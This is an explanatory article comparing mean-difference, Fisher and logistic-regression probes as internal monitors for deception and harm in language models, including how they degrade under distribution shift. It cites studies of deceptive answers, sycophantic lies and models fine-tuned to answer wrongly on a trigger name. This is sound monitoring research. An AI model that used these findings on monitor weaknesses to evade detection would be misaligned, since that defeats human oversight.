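# Mean-difference directions and learned probes as internal monitors of language models under distribution shift

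## What an internal monitor computes and how its direction is chosen

An internal monitor is a rule that scores the numbers a language model computes while it processes a text, and raises an alarm when the score is high enough. Developers build monitors to flag, for instance, deception in a model's answers or harmful requests from its users. The simplest monitors pick a direction in the space of those numbers and measure how far each new text's numbers lie along it. The direction can be the difference between two averages, or a learning algorithm can fit it to examples. Researchers disagree about which works better on text unlike the examples used to build the monitor, and much of the disagreement depends on fairly old ideas in statistics.

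### From activation to alarm

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, typically several thousand long. Each list is called an activation. Nobody chooses in advance what the individual numbers represent, but after training they contain a good deal of information about the text. A monitor is designed to extract one piece of that information.

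A linear monitor does this with a second list of the same length, the weights $w$. It multiplies each number in the activation $x$ by the weight in the same place and adds up the products, which gives the dot product

$$s(x) = w^\top x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d .$$

For example, if an activation has only three numbers, $(2, -1, 4)$, and the weights are $(0.5, 1, 0.25)$, the score is $1 - 1 + 1 = 1$. The monitor raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds a threshold set by the builder. With a threshold of 0.8, this example would trigger an alarm.

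Doubling every weight in $w$ doubles every score, and doubling the threshold then gives the same alarms. So only the direction of $w$ matters. Papers often add a constant to the score, or squash it into the range from 0 to 1 so that it looks like a probability. Neither step changes the ranking of texts by score.

A text of 500 tokens has 500 activations at each layer, so the builder must also decide which to read. Two common choices are the last token's activation and the average over all tokens. For a linear monitor, averaging the activations gives the same result as averaging the scores. The choice of which activations to read affects how well the monitor works. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested monitors for conversations in which a model's answer could do serious damage, and those that read only the last token consistently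 performed badly. They suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its tokens.

Internal monitors are attractive because they add little computation. The model already computes its activations in order to reply, so the only extra work is running the monitor itself (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a linear monitor that reads every layer takes hundreds of thousands of operations per token, while even a small separate model takes billions. Google and Anthropic have both run monitors of this kind on real traffic.

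When a monitor scores well, the activations carry information about the property in question, but the model may not use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, makes this point about this whole class of methods. A monitor can still work as an alarm if the model doesn't use the information. A related weakness is more serious. A monitor can also score well by detecting something that happens to accompany deception in the builder's examples, such as longer answers, which may be missing from the next batch of text.

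### Three ways to choose the weights

Every method discussed here starts with activations from texts that someone has sorted into two classes, such as honest (class 0) and deceptive (class 1).

The mean-difference direction is the average activation of one class minus the average activation of the other:

$$\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0 .$$

Setting $w = \delta$ gives the vector from the centre of the honest points to the centre of the deceptive ones. Researchers also call this direction difference-in-means or mass-mean. Marks and Tegmark (2023) used it in *The Geometry of Truth* to separate true statements from false ones and described it as "optimization-free". People often call it untrained.

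Calling $\delta$ "untrained" means that no algorithm searches for good weights. The builder computes it by subtracting one average from another, with no loss to minimise or penalty to tune. The method still needs labelled examples, as the alternatives do. If the labels are wrong, or the deceptive texts differ from the honest ones in some irrelevant way, the error directly affects $\delta$. The builder also usually needs labelled data to pick the layer and the threshold.

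What the mean difference leaves out is the scatter of activations around each average. The within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records that scatter. Its diagonal holds the variance of each number among examples of the same class, and its other entries show how strongly each pair of numbers varies together. Fisher's discriminant, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936, corrects the mean difference for it:

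$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta .$$

Multiplying by the inverse of $\Sigma$ lowers the weight on directions in which activations vary a lot within each class and raises it on directions in which they vary little. It also takes account of correlations. Suppose an activation had just two numbers, each with variance 1 within a class, and a within-class correlation of 0.8 between them. The first averages 2 higher in deceptive texts, while the second has the same average in both classes. Then $\delta = (2, 0)$, so the mean difference ignores the second number. But because the two are correlated, the second number can be used to estimate the noise in the first. Fisher's direction is proportional to $(1, -0.8)$, so the monitor subtracts 0.8 times the second number from the first, which removes most of that noise.

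The remaining option is a learned probe, a classifier on activations whose weights an algorithm fits to the labelled examples. Logistic regression is the usual algorithm. It converts each score into a probability that the text is deceptive,

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top x + b)}},$$

where $b$ is a constant that it fits along with the weights. It then charges a loss for each example: $-\log p$ if the text really is deceptive and $-\log(1-p)$ if it is honest. A confident mistake costs a lot and a confident correct answer almost nothing. The algorithm adjusts $w$ and $b$ step by step until the total loss stops falling, usually with an added penalty on large weights to stop it from chasing quirks of the sample.

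*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) contrasts the mean difference, which depends only on the two class averages, with logistic regression, which optimises its objective over all the training activations. Logistic regression can therefore find a better separating direction when the line between the averages separates the classes poorly. Examples it already classifies confidently add little to the loss, so the harder examples largely determine the direction.

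### Measuring how well a monitor separates the classes

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags. With a lower threshold, a monitor catches more deceptive texts but also flags more honest ones, so its catch rate means little without its false-alarm rate. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) therefore set each monitor's threshold so that all of them flag the same number of harmless prompts, then compare how many harmful prompts each one catches.

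The most common summary of a monitor's performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example (here, a deceptive text) scores above a random negative one. Random scoring gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

For a linear monitor, AUROC has a close connection to a simpler quantity, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). This is the gap between the two classes' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the score within a class:

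$$\mathrm{SNR}(w) = \frac{w^\top \delta}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}} .$$

Suppose that scores within each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Draw one deceptive and one honest text at random and subtract the honest score from the deceptive one. The result has mean $w^\top\delta$ and variance $2\,w^\top\Sigma\,w$, because two independent lots of noise add up. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is

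$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{SNR}}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$.

In the two-number case, the mean difference has an SNR of 2, so its AUROC is $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.92. Fisher's direction has an SNR of 3.33 and an AUROC of about 0.99.

Despite those similar figures, the two directions perform very differently at a strict threshold. With a threshold that flags 1% of honest texts, the mean difference in this example would catch about 37% of the deceptive ones and Fisher's direction about 84%. Real monitors also miss many cases at strict thresholds. On data unlike its training set, the best monitor that McKenzie and colleagues built caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the best language-model monitor they compared it with caught 55%. For this reason, *Cost-Effective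 Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, replaces ordinary AUROC with a version limited to false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

The Gaussian assumption applies only to the score, which is a weighted sum of thousands of activation values and so tends to look Gaussian even when the individual values do not. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, checked this on three open models and 24 datasets. Most score distributions were close to symmetric, with tails about as heavy as a Gaussian's, and the measured AUROCs were close to the formula's predictions. Most of the severely heavy-tailed cases came from a single dataset of sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear.

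The $\delta$ and $\Sigma$ in the SNR formula describe the data that the monitor is scoring, so the same weights can have a quite different SNR if those data change.

Distribution shift is any such difference between the data used to build a monitor and the data it is later applied to. For example, Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Some shifts hurt performance far more than others. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained logistic regression to tell correct medical answers from wrong ones, then varied one property of the data at a time. Moving to unfamiliar specialties lowered AUROC by 0.03 on average, and moving from textbook prose to other writing styles lowered it by about 0.10. Switching to a different collection of exam questions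 lowered it by 0.21, which left the probe not far above chance.

### An optimal direction that can transfer worse

In theory, Fisher's discriminant, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, is the best of the three directions because no other set of weights has a higher SNR. The mean difference can match its SNR but not exceed it. Ying and colleagues give the standard proof. They stretch and rotate the space until the within-class noise is equally strong in every direction, so the best direction points from one class average to the other. Converting that direction back to the original units gives Fisher's discriminant. For Gaussian scores, the highest SNR also gives the highest AUROC.

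Measurements on shifted data do not always match this ranking. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer questions wrongly when the prompt contained the name "Bob". They fitted monitors for the correct answer on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt, which the models answered truthfully, and tested the monitors on hard questions with "Bob" in the prompt. Their measure is 0 for a monitor that does no better than one fitted to Bob's errors and 1 for a monitor that does as well as one fitted to the truth in Alice's prompts. The mean difference averaged 0.69, logistic regression 0.68 and Fisher's discriminant 0.60.

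The 0.01 difference between the first two methods is not meaningful, but Fisher's deficit is harder to dismiss. Excluding two datasets whose values Mallen and colleagues call noisy, the deficit was largest on subtraction problems, where the mean difference scored 0.68 and Fisher's discriminant 0.35. However, Fisher's discriminant scored higher on questions about whether one sentence implies another, with 0.78 against 0.65. The best method overall was a learned probe that applied logistic regression to pairs of activations, one with the true answer appended and one with the false. It scored 0.75.

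Logistic regression also sometimes performs worse than the mean difference when the data change. In Mishra and colleagues' medical experiments, changing the writing style lowered AUROC by an average of 0.075 for the mean difference and 0.095 for logistic regression, a small gap for test sets of 200 items per model. On clinical notes, the style furthest from the training text, the mean difference had the higher AUROC in all four models, by 0.07 on average.

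In a deception experiment in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), logistic regression on last-token activations did better than the mean-difference direction on data like its training set (0.996 to 0.948) but worse on two unfamiliar datasets pooled together (0.571 to 0.696). With activations averaged over tokens instead, logistic regression had the best pooled result of any method, 0.722.

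None of this contradicts the theorem, which concerns the true $\delta$ and $\Sigma$ of the data being scored. The builder of a monitor can only estimate them from a limited sample of other data.

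## How the mean difference, Fisher's discriminant and logistic regression are related

Fisher's discriminant favours directions in which activations vary little, and a small sample tends to make the smallest variances look even smaller than they are. A common remedy is to add a constant $\lambda$ to the variances before inverting the covariance matrix:

$$w(\lambda) = (\hat\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\hat\delta .$$

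The hats mark estimates from the training examples, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Statisticians call this method regularised discriminant analysis. The constant $\lambda$ controls the amount of shrinkage, and changing it gradually turns Fisher's discriminant into the mean difference.

### From Fisher's discriminant to the mean difference

When $\lambda = 0$, the formula is Fisher's discriminant, provided that $\hat\Sigma$ is invertible. When $\lambda$ is very large, the matrix in brackets is almost $\lambda I$, so the weights are close to $\hat\delta/\lambda$, which has the same direction as the mean difference. In *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, Dobriban and Wager (2015) take both limits to recover older results about the two methods.

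For values in between, it helps to rotate the axes so that the numbers in an activation no longer correlate within a class. If the training examples have variance $\ell_i$ along axis $i$ and the class averages differ by $g_i$, the weight on that axis is

$$\frac{g_i}{\ell_i + \lambda} .$$

Where $\ell_i$ is much larger than $\lambda$, the weight is close to Fisher's. Where $\ell_i$ is much smaller, the weight is about $g_i/\lambda$, as in the mean difference. Whether $\lambda$ is large therefore depends on the scale of the activations. For example, $\lambda = 1$ is heavy shrinkage if typical variances are 0.01, but has almost no effect if they are 100.

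The two-number example from the previous section shows the whole range. Each number has variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and only the first differs between the classes, by 2. Working out the inverse gives a direction proportional to

$$\left(1,\; -\frac{0.8}{1+\lambda}\right).$$

| $\lambda$ | Direction | Angle from the mean difference | SNR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher) | (1, −0.8) | 39° | 3.33 | 0.991 |
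| 1 | (1, −0.4) | 22° | 2.77 | 0.975 |
| 9 | (1, −0.08) | 5° | 2.13 | 0.934 |
| Infinite (mean difference) | (1, 0) | 0° | 2.00 | 0.921 |

Shrinkage only lowers the SNR here, because the example uses the true correlation. If the true correlation were instead 0 and the 0.8 had arisen by chance in the training sample, the directions would stay the same but their ranking would reverse: the SNR would be 1.56 at $\lambda = 0$, 1.86 at $\lambda = 1$ and 2 for the mean difference.

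With real activations, $\hat\Sigma$ often has no inverse, so $\lambda$ cannot be 0. For example, if there are 500 labelled texts and each activation has 4,096 numbers, training examples of the same class do not vary along at least 3,598 independent directions. The formula still works for any positive $\lambda$, but as $\lambda$ approaches 0, the weights $g_i/\lambda$ on these zero-variance axes dominate all the others. The monitor then gives every honest training text one score and every deceptive training text another. This separates the training classes perfectly, but any 500 texts would give the same result, barring coincidences.

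### Setting the amount of shrinkage

The statistician Jerome Friedman proposed regularised discriminant analysis in a 1988 report that became a journal article the following year. Friedman (1988), in *Regularized Discriminant Analysis*, starts from a more general problem, in which each class may have its own covariance matrix. One setting blends those separate matrices with their pooled average. Full pooling gives a linear rule, like the monitors discussed here, and anything less gives a curved boundary. The other setting, $\gamma$, runs from 0 to 1 and blends the result with a multiple of the identity matrix. With full pooling, this is

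$$\hat\Sigma_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\,\hat\Sigma + \gamma\, m I ,$$

where $m$ is the average variance of the numbers in an activation. Dividing through by $1-\gamma$ shows that this gives the same direction as $\lambda = \gamma m/(1-\gamma)$. In the table above, $\lambda = 1$ corresponds to $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 9$ to $\gamma = 0.9$. At $\gamma = 1$, the rule assigns each text to the class with the nearer average, which is the mean-difference monitor with its threshold halfway between the averages.

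Friedman picks both settings by cross-validation. The procedure leaves out one training example, builds the rule on the rest and checks whether the rule classifies the omitted example correctly. It repeats this for every example and each of 25 to 50 combinations of settings, then keeps the combination with the fewest errors.

The amount of shrinkage that cross-validation chooses depends on where the difference between the classes lies. Friedman simulated three classes with the same covariance matrix, whose largest variance was 100 times its smallest, and trained on 40 examples of 20 measurements each. When the class averages differed mostly in low-variance directions, cross-validation chose an average $\gamma$ of 0.19. The error rate was 27%, slightly worse than the 24% for ordinary discriminant analysis (Fisher's method for several classes). When the averages differed mostly in high-variance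 directions, it chose 0.70, and the error rate was 14%, compared with 24% for ordinary discriminant analysis. This is expected because shrinkage gives less weight to low-variance directions, which contain little useful signal in the second case.

Cross-validation was much worse at predicting how well the chosen rule would do. Its error estimates were about 20% too low on average and had almost no correlation with the actual error rate across training samples. It also tests only on examples from the training data, so a builder can't use it to find how much shrinkage would suit a different kind of text.

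Another approach is to calculate the amount of shrinkage directly. Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, look for the blend of $\hat\Sigma$ and $mI$ that comes closest to the true covariance matrix. Suppose a share $\rho$ of the blend is $mI$. Its expected squared error is then

$$\rho^2 a^2 + (1-\rho)^2 b^2 ,$$

where $a^2$ is the squared distance from the true matrix to $mI$, and $b^2$ is the expected squared distance from the true matrix to the sample estimate. (Squared distance here means the sum of squared differences between entries, divided by the number of rows. The derivation treats $m$ as the true average variance.) Setting the derivative to zero gives

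$$\rho = \frac{b^2}{a^2+b^2} .$$

So more shrinkage is needed when the estimate is noisy, and less when correlations are strong or variances are very unequal. On the earlier scale, the amount of shrinkage is $\lambda = m\,b^2/a^2$.

In the two-number example, $a^2 = 0.64$. With $n$ Gaussian training examples and known class averages, $b^2 = 3.64/n$. With 10 training examples, $\rho = 0.36$ and the direction is $(1, -0.51)$. With 100, $\rho = 0.05$ and the direction is $(1, -0.76)$, which is already close to Fisher's direction.

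A builder doesn't know $a^2$ or $b^2$, but can estimate the ratio from the data. Let $x_k$ be the $k$th training activation minus its class average. The matrix $x_k x_k^\top$ is a very crude estimate of the covariance from one example, and $\hat\Sigma$ is the average of these. Their spread around that average indicates how noisy it is, so the estimated share is

$$\hat\rho = \frac{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_k \lVert x_kx_k^\top - \hat\Sigma\rVert^2}{\lVert \hat\Sigma - mI\rVert^2} ,$$

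capped at 1. Ledoit and Wolf prove that, when the sample size and the number of variables grow together, no other blend of the two matrices has a lower expected error. The blended matrix also has an inverse even when there are fewer examples than variables.

Ledoit and Wolf's formula is designed to give the best estimate of the covariance matrix, which isn't quite the same as giving the best monitor, and it doesn't use $\hat\delta$. Friedman's two simulations had the same covariance matrix, so the formula would give about the same amount of shrinkage in both. But the amounts selected by cross-validation were very different, and shrinkage helped far more in one simulation than in the other. The formula is a stable default that takes little compute, but I expect cross-validation to do better when there are enough labelled examples to run it properly.

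### Naive Bayes and standardised activations

The naive Bayes rule lies between ignoring $\hat\Sigma$ and using all of it. It treats the numbers in an activation as independent within each class, so it keeps their variances and drops their correlations:

$$w_j = \frac{\hat\delta_j}{\hat\sigma_j^2} ,$$

where $\hat\sigma_j^2$ is the within-class variance of the $j$th number. If all the variances are equal, the division changes nothing but the length of $w$, and naive Bayes is the same as the mean difference.

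The statistical literature often doesn't distinguish the mean difference from naive Bayes. Dobriban and Wager assume equal variances and then call the large-$\lambda$ limit an "independence rule", another name for naive Bayes. Wang and Jiang (2018), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, make the same assumption, and the rule they analyse as naive Bayes is the plain mean difference. Their results carry over to the naive Bayes rule on activations only if the variances are similar.

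When the variances differ, the mean difference and naive Bayes can perform very differently. Take two uncorrelated numbers with variances 1 and 100, whose class averages differ by 1 and 5. The mean difference is $(1, 5)$, so the noisy second number dominates the score and the SNR is only 0.52, compared with 1 for the first number alone. Naive Bayes uses $(1, 0.05)$ and reaches 1.12, the highest possible value, because the numbers are uncorrelated. In the earlier example, with equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, naive Bayes does no better than the mean difference.

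Many builders standardise activations first: they subtract each number's average and divide by its standard deviation. Subtracting the average only moves the threshold. Dividing by the standard deviation affects each method differently:

- The mean difference turns into naive Bayes, if the builder uses within-class standard deviations. The scaling divides $\hat\delta_j$ by $\hat\sigma_j$, and the monitor then applies that weight to an activation that is itself divided by $\hat\sigma_j$.
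- Fisher's discriminant gives the same scores as before, because the inverse covariance matrix cancels any change of units. Naive Bayes is also unaffected.
- Regularised discriminant analysis becomes $(\hat\Sigma + \lambda \hat D)^{-1}\hat\delta$ in the original units, where $\hat D$ is $\hat\Sigma$ with its correlations removed. More shrinkage now leads towards naive Bayes.

Friedman notes that the choice of units matters in this way, and suggests that within-class standard deviations may be more natural units than overall ones. The overall variance includes the gap between the classes. With balanced classes it is $\sigma_j^2 + \delta_j^2/4$, so a number with a within-class variance of 1 and a gap of 2 has an overall variance of 2, and standardising by the overall figure gives it half the weight it has in naive Bayes. The reduction is largest for the numbers that separate the classes best.

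### Where logistic regression fits

Logistic regression never calculates a covariance matrix, but its penalty has much the same effect as $\lambda$. Suppose it minimises the average loss plus a penalty $\frac{\kappa}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$. The gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,x_i ,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a deceptive text and 0 for an honest one, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability of deception. With all weights and the constant at zero, every $p_i$ is ½. If the classes are balanced, each deceptive text contributes $-x_i/2$ and each honest text $+x_i/2$, so the gradient is exactly $-\hat\delta/4$.

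Under a strong penalty the weights stay close to zero, and the gradient stays close to that value. The penalty's pull, $\kappa w$, has to balance it, which gives

$$w \approx \frac{\hat\delta}{4\kappa} .$$

So a heavily penalised probe has almost the same direction as the mean difference. Stopping training early has a similar effect, since gradient descent from zero takes its first step along $\hat\delta$. With unbalanced classes, the same holds if the algorithm first fits the constant $b$ without a penalty.

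A somewhat weaker penalty brings in the covariance. While scores are small, the curvature of the loss is close to ¼ for every example, and solving for the weights gives a direction close to

$$(\hat\Sigma + 4\kappa I)^{-1}\hat\delta .$$

This is regularised discriminant analysis with $\lambda = 4\kappa$. The match is exact if the builder fits the labels by least squares instead. Lee and Wang note in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?* that ordinary least squares gives Fisher's direction. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2010) relate the regularised version to ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared weights, in *Regularized Discriminant Analysis, Ridge Regression and Beyond*.

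The approximation for logistic regression becomes inaccurate as scores grow. At a score of 2, the curvature has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.10. Without a penalty, the result depends on whether some direction separates the training classes perfectly. If none does, the algorithm converges to finite weights, which approach Fisher's direction when there is plenty of Gaussian data. If one does, doubling weights that separate the classes always lowers the loss, so no set of weights is best and the algorithm converges only in direction.

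That direction is the maximum-margin direction, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. When the weights have length $t$, an example at distance $r_i$ on the correct side of the boundary has a loss of about $e^{-t r_i}$. For large $t$, the nearest examples contribute most of the total loss, so lowering the loss means moving the boundary farther from them.

The maximum-margin direction can be far from the mean difference. For example, if two deceptive texts are at $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 6)$ and two honest ones are at $(-1, 0)$ and $(-1, -6)$, the mean difference is $(2, 6)$, which points mostly along the second coordinate. The maximum-margin direction is $(1, 0)$, which leaves all four texts at a distance of 1 from the boundary. Any tilt towards the second coordinate would bring the boundary closer to the texts at $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. As the penalty weakens from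 very strong to nothing, logistic regression moves from the mean difference to the maximum-margin direction. Regularised discriminant analysis also ends at $(1, 0)$ here, because neither class varies in the first coordinate, but in general the two methods have different endpoints on separable data.

The training data for monitors are usually separable. Some direction will almost always separate 500 activations of 4,096 numbers each, even if the labels are random. The penalty or the stopping time therefore strongly influences which direction a probe learns. Standardising also matters, because it changes how strongly the penalty affects each number.

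### Efron's comparison of logistic regression and discriminant analysis

In 1975 the statistician Bradley Efron compared how efficiently logistic regression and Fisher's discriminant use training examples when Fisher's assumptions hold. In this setting, both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, there are many more examples than variables, and neither method uses a penalty. The error rates of both methods then approach the lowest possible rate as the sample grows, and Efron compared how far above it they remain on average.

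The answer depends on how well separated the classes are, which the table gives as the highest SNR of any direction. The efficiency figures are Efron's for balanced classes, as reprinted by Lee and Wang. An efficiency of 0.5 means logistic regression needs twice as many examples as Fisher's discriminant to do equally well.

| Highest SNR | Lowest possible error rate | Efficiency of logistic regression | Examples needed, relative to discriminant analysis |
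|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.995 | 1.0 times |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.899 | 1.1 times |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.641 | 1.6 times |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.343 | 2.9 times |

Discriminant analysis uses every example to estimate the class averages and the covariance, while logistic regression learns mostly from examples near the boundary, which are few when the classes are well separated. The support vector machine, which maximizes the margin directly, is even less efficient (0.541 at an SNR of 3).

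These ratios correspond to small differences in error rate. With five variables, 200 examples and an SNR of 3, Lee and Wang's large-sample formula implies an error rate of about 7.0% for discriminant analysis and 7.2% for logistic regression. The setting also favours discriminant analysis because it satisfies that method's assumptions exactly. Logistic regression's only assumption about the distribution of activations is that the log-odds of deception are linear in them, so it depends less on the activations being Gaussian.

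Efron's setting also differs from that of most monitors because it has far more examples than variables. When examples are scarce, a mean-difference monitor and a learned probe differ largely in shrinkage. A probe with a strong penalty has almost the same direction as the mean difference and should succeed and fail on almost the same texts, while a probe with a weak penalty can have a quite different direction. If the mean difference beats logistic regression in an experiment, the reason may only be that the penalty was too weak.

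## What it costs to estimate correlations from few examples

Fisher's discriminant requires an estimate of the within-class covariance matrix. For activations of 4,096 numbers, that matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, while the mean difference has 4,096. People building monitors usually have hundreds or a few thousand labelled texts. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), for example, compares monitors built from 400 examples, with activations of 2,048 to 2,560 numbers. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), probes trained on 90 examples reached AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 across six models, and probes trained on 900 reached 0.89 to 0.96. A small sample can therefore produce a usable monitor, but estimation error still lowers its performance.

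When the test and training texts come from the same distribution, the mean difference can have a higher SNR than Fisher's discriminant only because of estimation error. Statisticians have calculated the size of this error fairly precisely.

### Bickel and Levina's theorem

The best-known result favours ignoring correlations. Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, wanted to explain why rules that wrongly treat variables as independent often classify better than rules that estimate the dependence. They compare Fisher's discriminant with naive Bayes, which ignores correlations. Their theorem has four assumptions:

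- Both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and are equally common.
- The eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ (the variances along axes rotated so that nothing correlates) stay between two fixed positive limits as the number of coordinates $d$ grows.
- The best possible SNR is at least some constant $c$.
- The class averages lie in a restricted set, in which later coordinates must contribute less and less.

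Let $n$ be the number of training examples per class. If $d/n$ goes to infinity, the worst-case error rate of Fisher's discriminant goes to ½, which is the error rate of a coin toss. If $(\log d)/n$ goes to 0, the worst-case error rate of naive Bayes goes to

$$\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{K}}{1+K}\,c\right),$$

where $\bar\Phi(z) = 1-\Phi(z)$ and $K$ is the largest possible ratio between the biggest and smallest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. The logarithm makes the second condition much easier to meet: with 4,096 coordinates and 200 examples per class, $d/n$ is 20 but $(\log d)/n$ is only 0.04.

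Bickel and Levina prove the result for Fisher's discriminant by showing that it fails in one case, $\Sigma = I$. When the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, they use the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero variances and gives no weight to any other direction. The weights therefore lie in the small subspace in which the training examples vary. Since the noise is equally strong in every direction, this subspace is randomly oriented and contains only a small part of $\delta$. For example, 51 examples per class vary in 100 directions out of 4,096, which on average contain 2.4% of the squared length of $\delta$. If the best SNR in the full space is 4, the best in a typical subspace of this kind is about 0.6, even if the builder knows the class averages exactly.

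This part of the theorem depends heavily on the pseudo-inverse. Adding a tiny $\lambda$ has the opposite effect, because the zero-variance directions then dominate. When examples are very scarce, those directions contain nearly all of the estimated mean difference, so in the $\Sigma = I$ case the monitor is almost the mean difference and performs about as well. The choice also matters in real software. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (Qu, 2026) studied a family of discriminant methods on language-model embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text). When every class had the same number of examples, the pseudo-inverse removed exactly the subspace that contained all the differences between classes. Changing the number of processor threads then changed the accuracy of some methods by up to 12 percentage points.

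The proof for naive Bayes has three steps. First, the chance that any of the $d$ estimated variances is off by more than a given percentage is at most $2d$ times a quantity that shrinks exponentially with $n$. So all the variances become accurate together. Second, the restriction on the class averages allows an estimator whose total error vanishes. In the limit, naive Bayes therefore performs as if the builder knew the averages and variances. What remains is the cost of ignoring correlations. Let $R$ be the correlation matrix and $u$ the mean difference with each entry divided by its standard deviation. The SNR of naive Bayes, as a share of the best SNR, is

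$$\frac{u^\top u}{\sqrt{(u^\top R\,u)(u^\top R^{-1}u)}} \;\ge\; \frac{2\sqrt{K}}{1+K}.$$

The bound is the Kantorovich inequality, a standard result about matrices. The worst case occurs when the mean difference is split equally between the direction with the most variance and the direction with the least.

If $e$ is the lowest possible error rate, the error rate of naive Bayes is then at most

$$\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{2\sqrt{K}}{1+K}\;\bar\Phi^{-1}(e)\right).$$

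The table shows this bound for $e = 5\%$, along with the AUROC for the same SNR.

| $K$ | Guaranteed share of the best SNR | Worst-case error rate | Worst-case AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 57% | 17% | 0.91 |
| 30 | 35% | 28% | 0.79 |
| 100 | 20% | 37% | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 49% | 0.52 |

Bickel and Levina describe the loss as modest for moderate $K$, and estimate that $K$ is about 30 for a well-known leukaemia dataset. But the guarantee disappears as $K$ grows, and even weak correlations can make $K$ large. If every pair of 4,096 numbers had a correlation of 0.1, $K$ would be about 456 and the worst-case error rate would be 44%.

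The same inequality holds for the plain mean difference if $K$ is the eigenvalue ratio of the covariance matrix instead of the correlation matrix. That ratio also depends on how much the variances of individual numbers differ, so it can be far larger on raw activations than on standardised ones.

### How unequal the variances of activations are

The variance of activations differs greatly between directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures this in Pythia-160M, a small open model, using 65,705 activations from 88 articles. In the middle layers, a single direction accounts for up to 93% of the variance. That share is only 4% to 5% in versions of the model with random weights, so the imbalance comes from training. In the trained model, the share falls to 6% after the final normalisation step, which rescales each activation.

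Models differ in how much of their variance lies in a few directions. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that one or two directions account for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and the GPT-2 models, where a few coordinates take extremely large values (about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B). Llama-3-8B and OLMo-7B have no such outliers, and it takes hundreds of directions to account for the same share.

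A small sample doesn't give a reliable estimate of $K$, because the smallest eigenvalues are the hardest to estimate. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) reports ratios below 400,000 at every layer of a model, based on 600 prompts, but it first adds 0.001 to every variance. With only 600 prompts, most directions have no measured variance, so the smallest eigenvalue is 0.001 by construction, and the ratio mainly reflects that choice. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) instead fits a power law to the eigenvalues inside feed-forward layers, in which the $k$th largest is proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$. With 4,096 coordinates, an exponent of 0.5 would give a $K$ of 64, and an exponent of 1 would give 4,096.

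With ratios like these, Bickel and Levina's theorem guarantees almost nothing for a mean-difference monitor on raw activations. Such a monitor may still work, since the worst case requires a very particular mean difference. If the mean difference lies entirely along directions of similar variance, ignoring the covariance reduces accuracy only slightly, however large $K$ is.

In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026), changes along the eight highest-variance directions of GPT-2's final layer affected the model's output only a fifth as much as changes along random directions. Keeping only the 32 highest-variance directions made GPT-2's predictions far worse. If the properties that monitors look for are also mostly in low-variance directions, high-variance directions add noise but little signal to the mean difference, and correcting for the covariance helps more. This evidence is only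 suggestive, because a direction can separate two classes of text without having much effect on the model's next word.

### Noise in the class averages

Estimating the mean difference also introduces errors, a problem that Bickel and Levina rule out by restricting the class averages. *High-Dimensional Classification Using Features Annealed Independence Rules* (Fan and Fan, 2008) drops that restriction and shows that naive Bayes can then do no better than guessing, even when the classes are perfectly separable. This is because small errors in thousands of averages add up, even though each average may be accurate.

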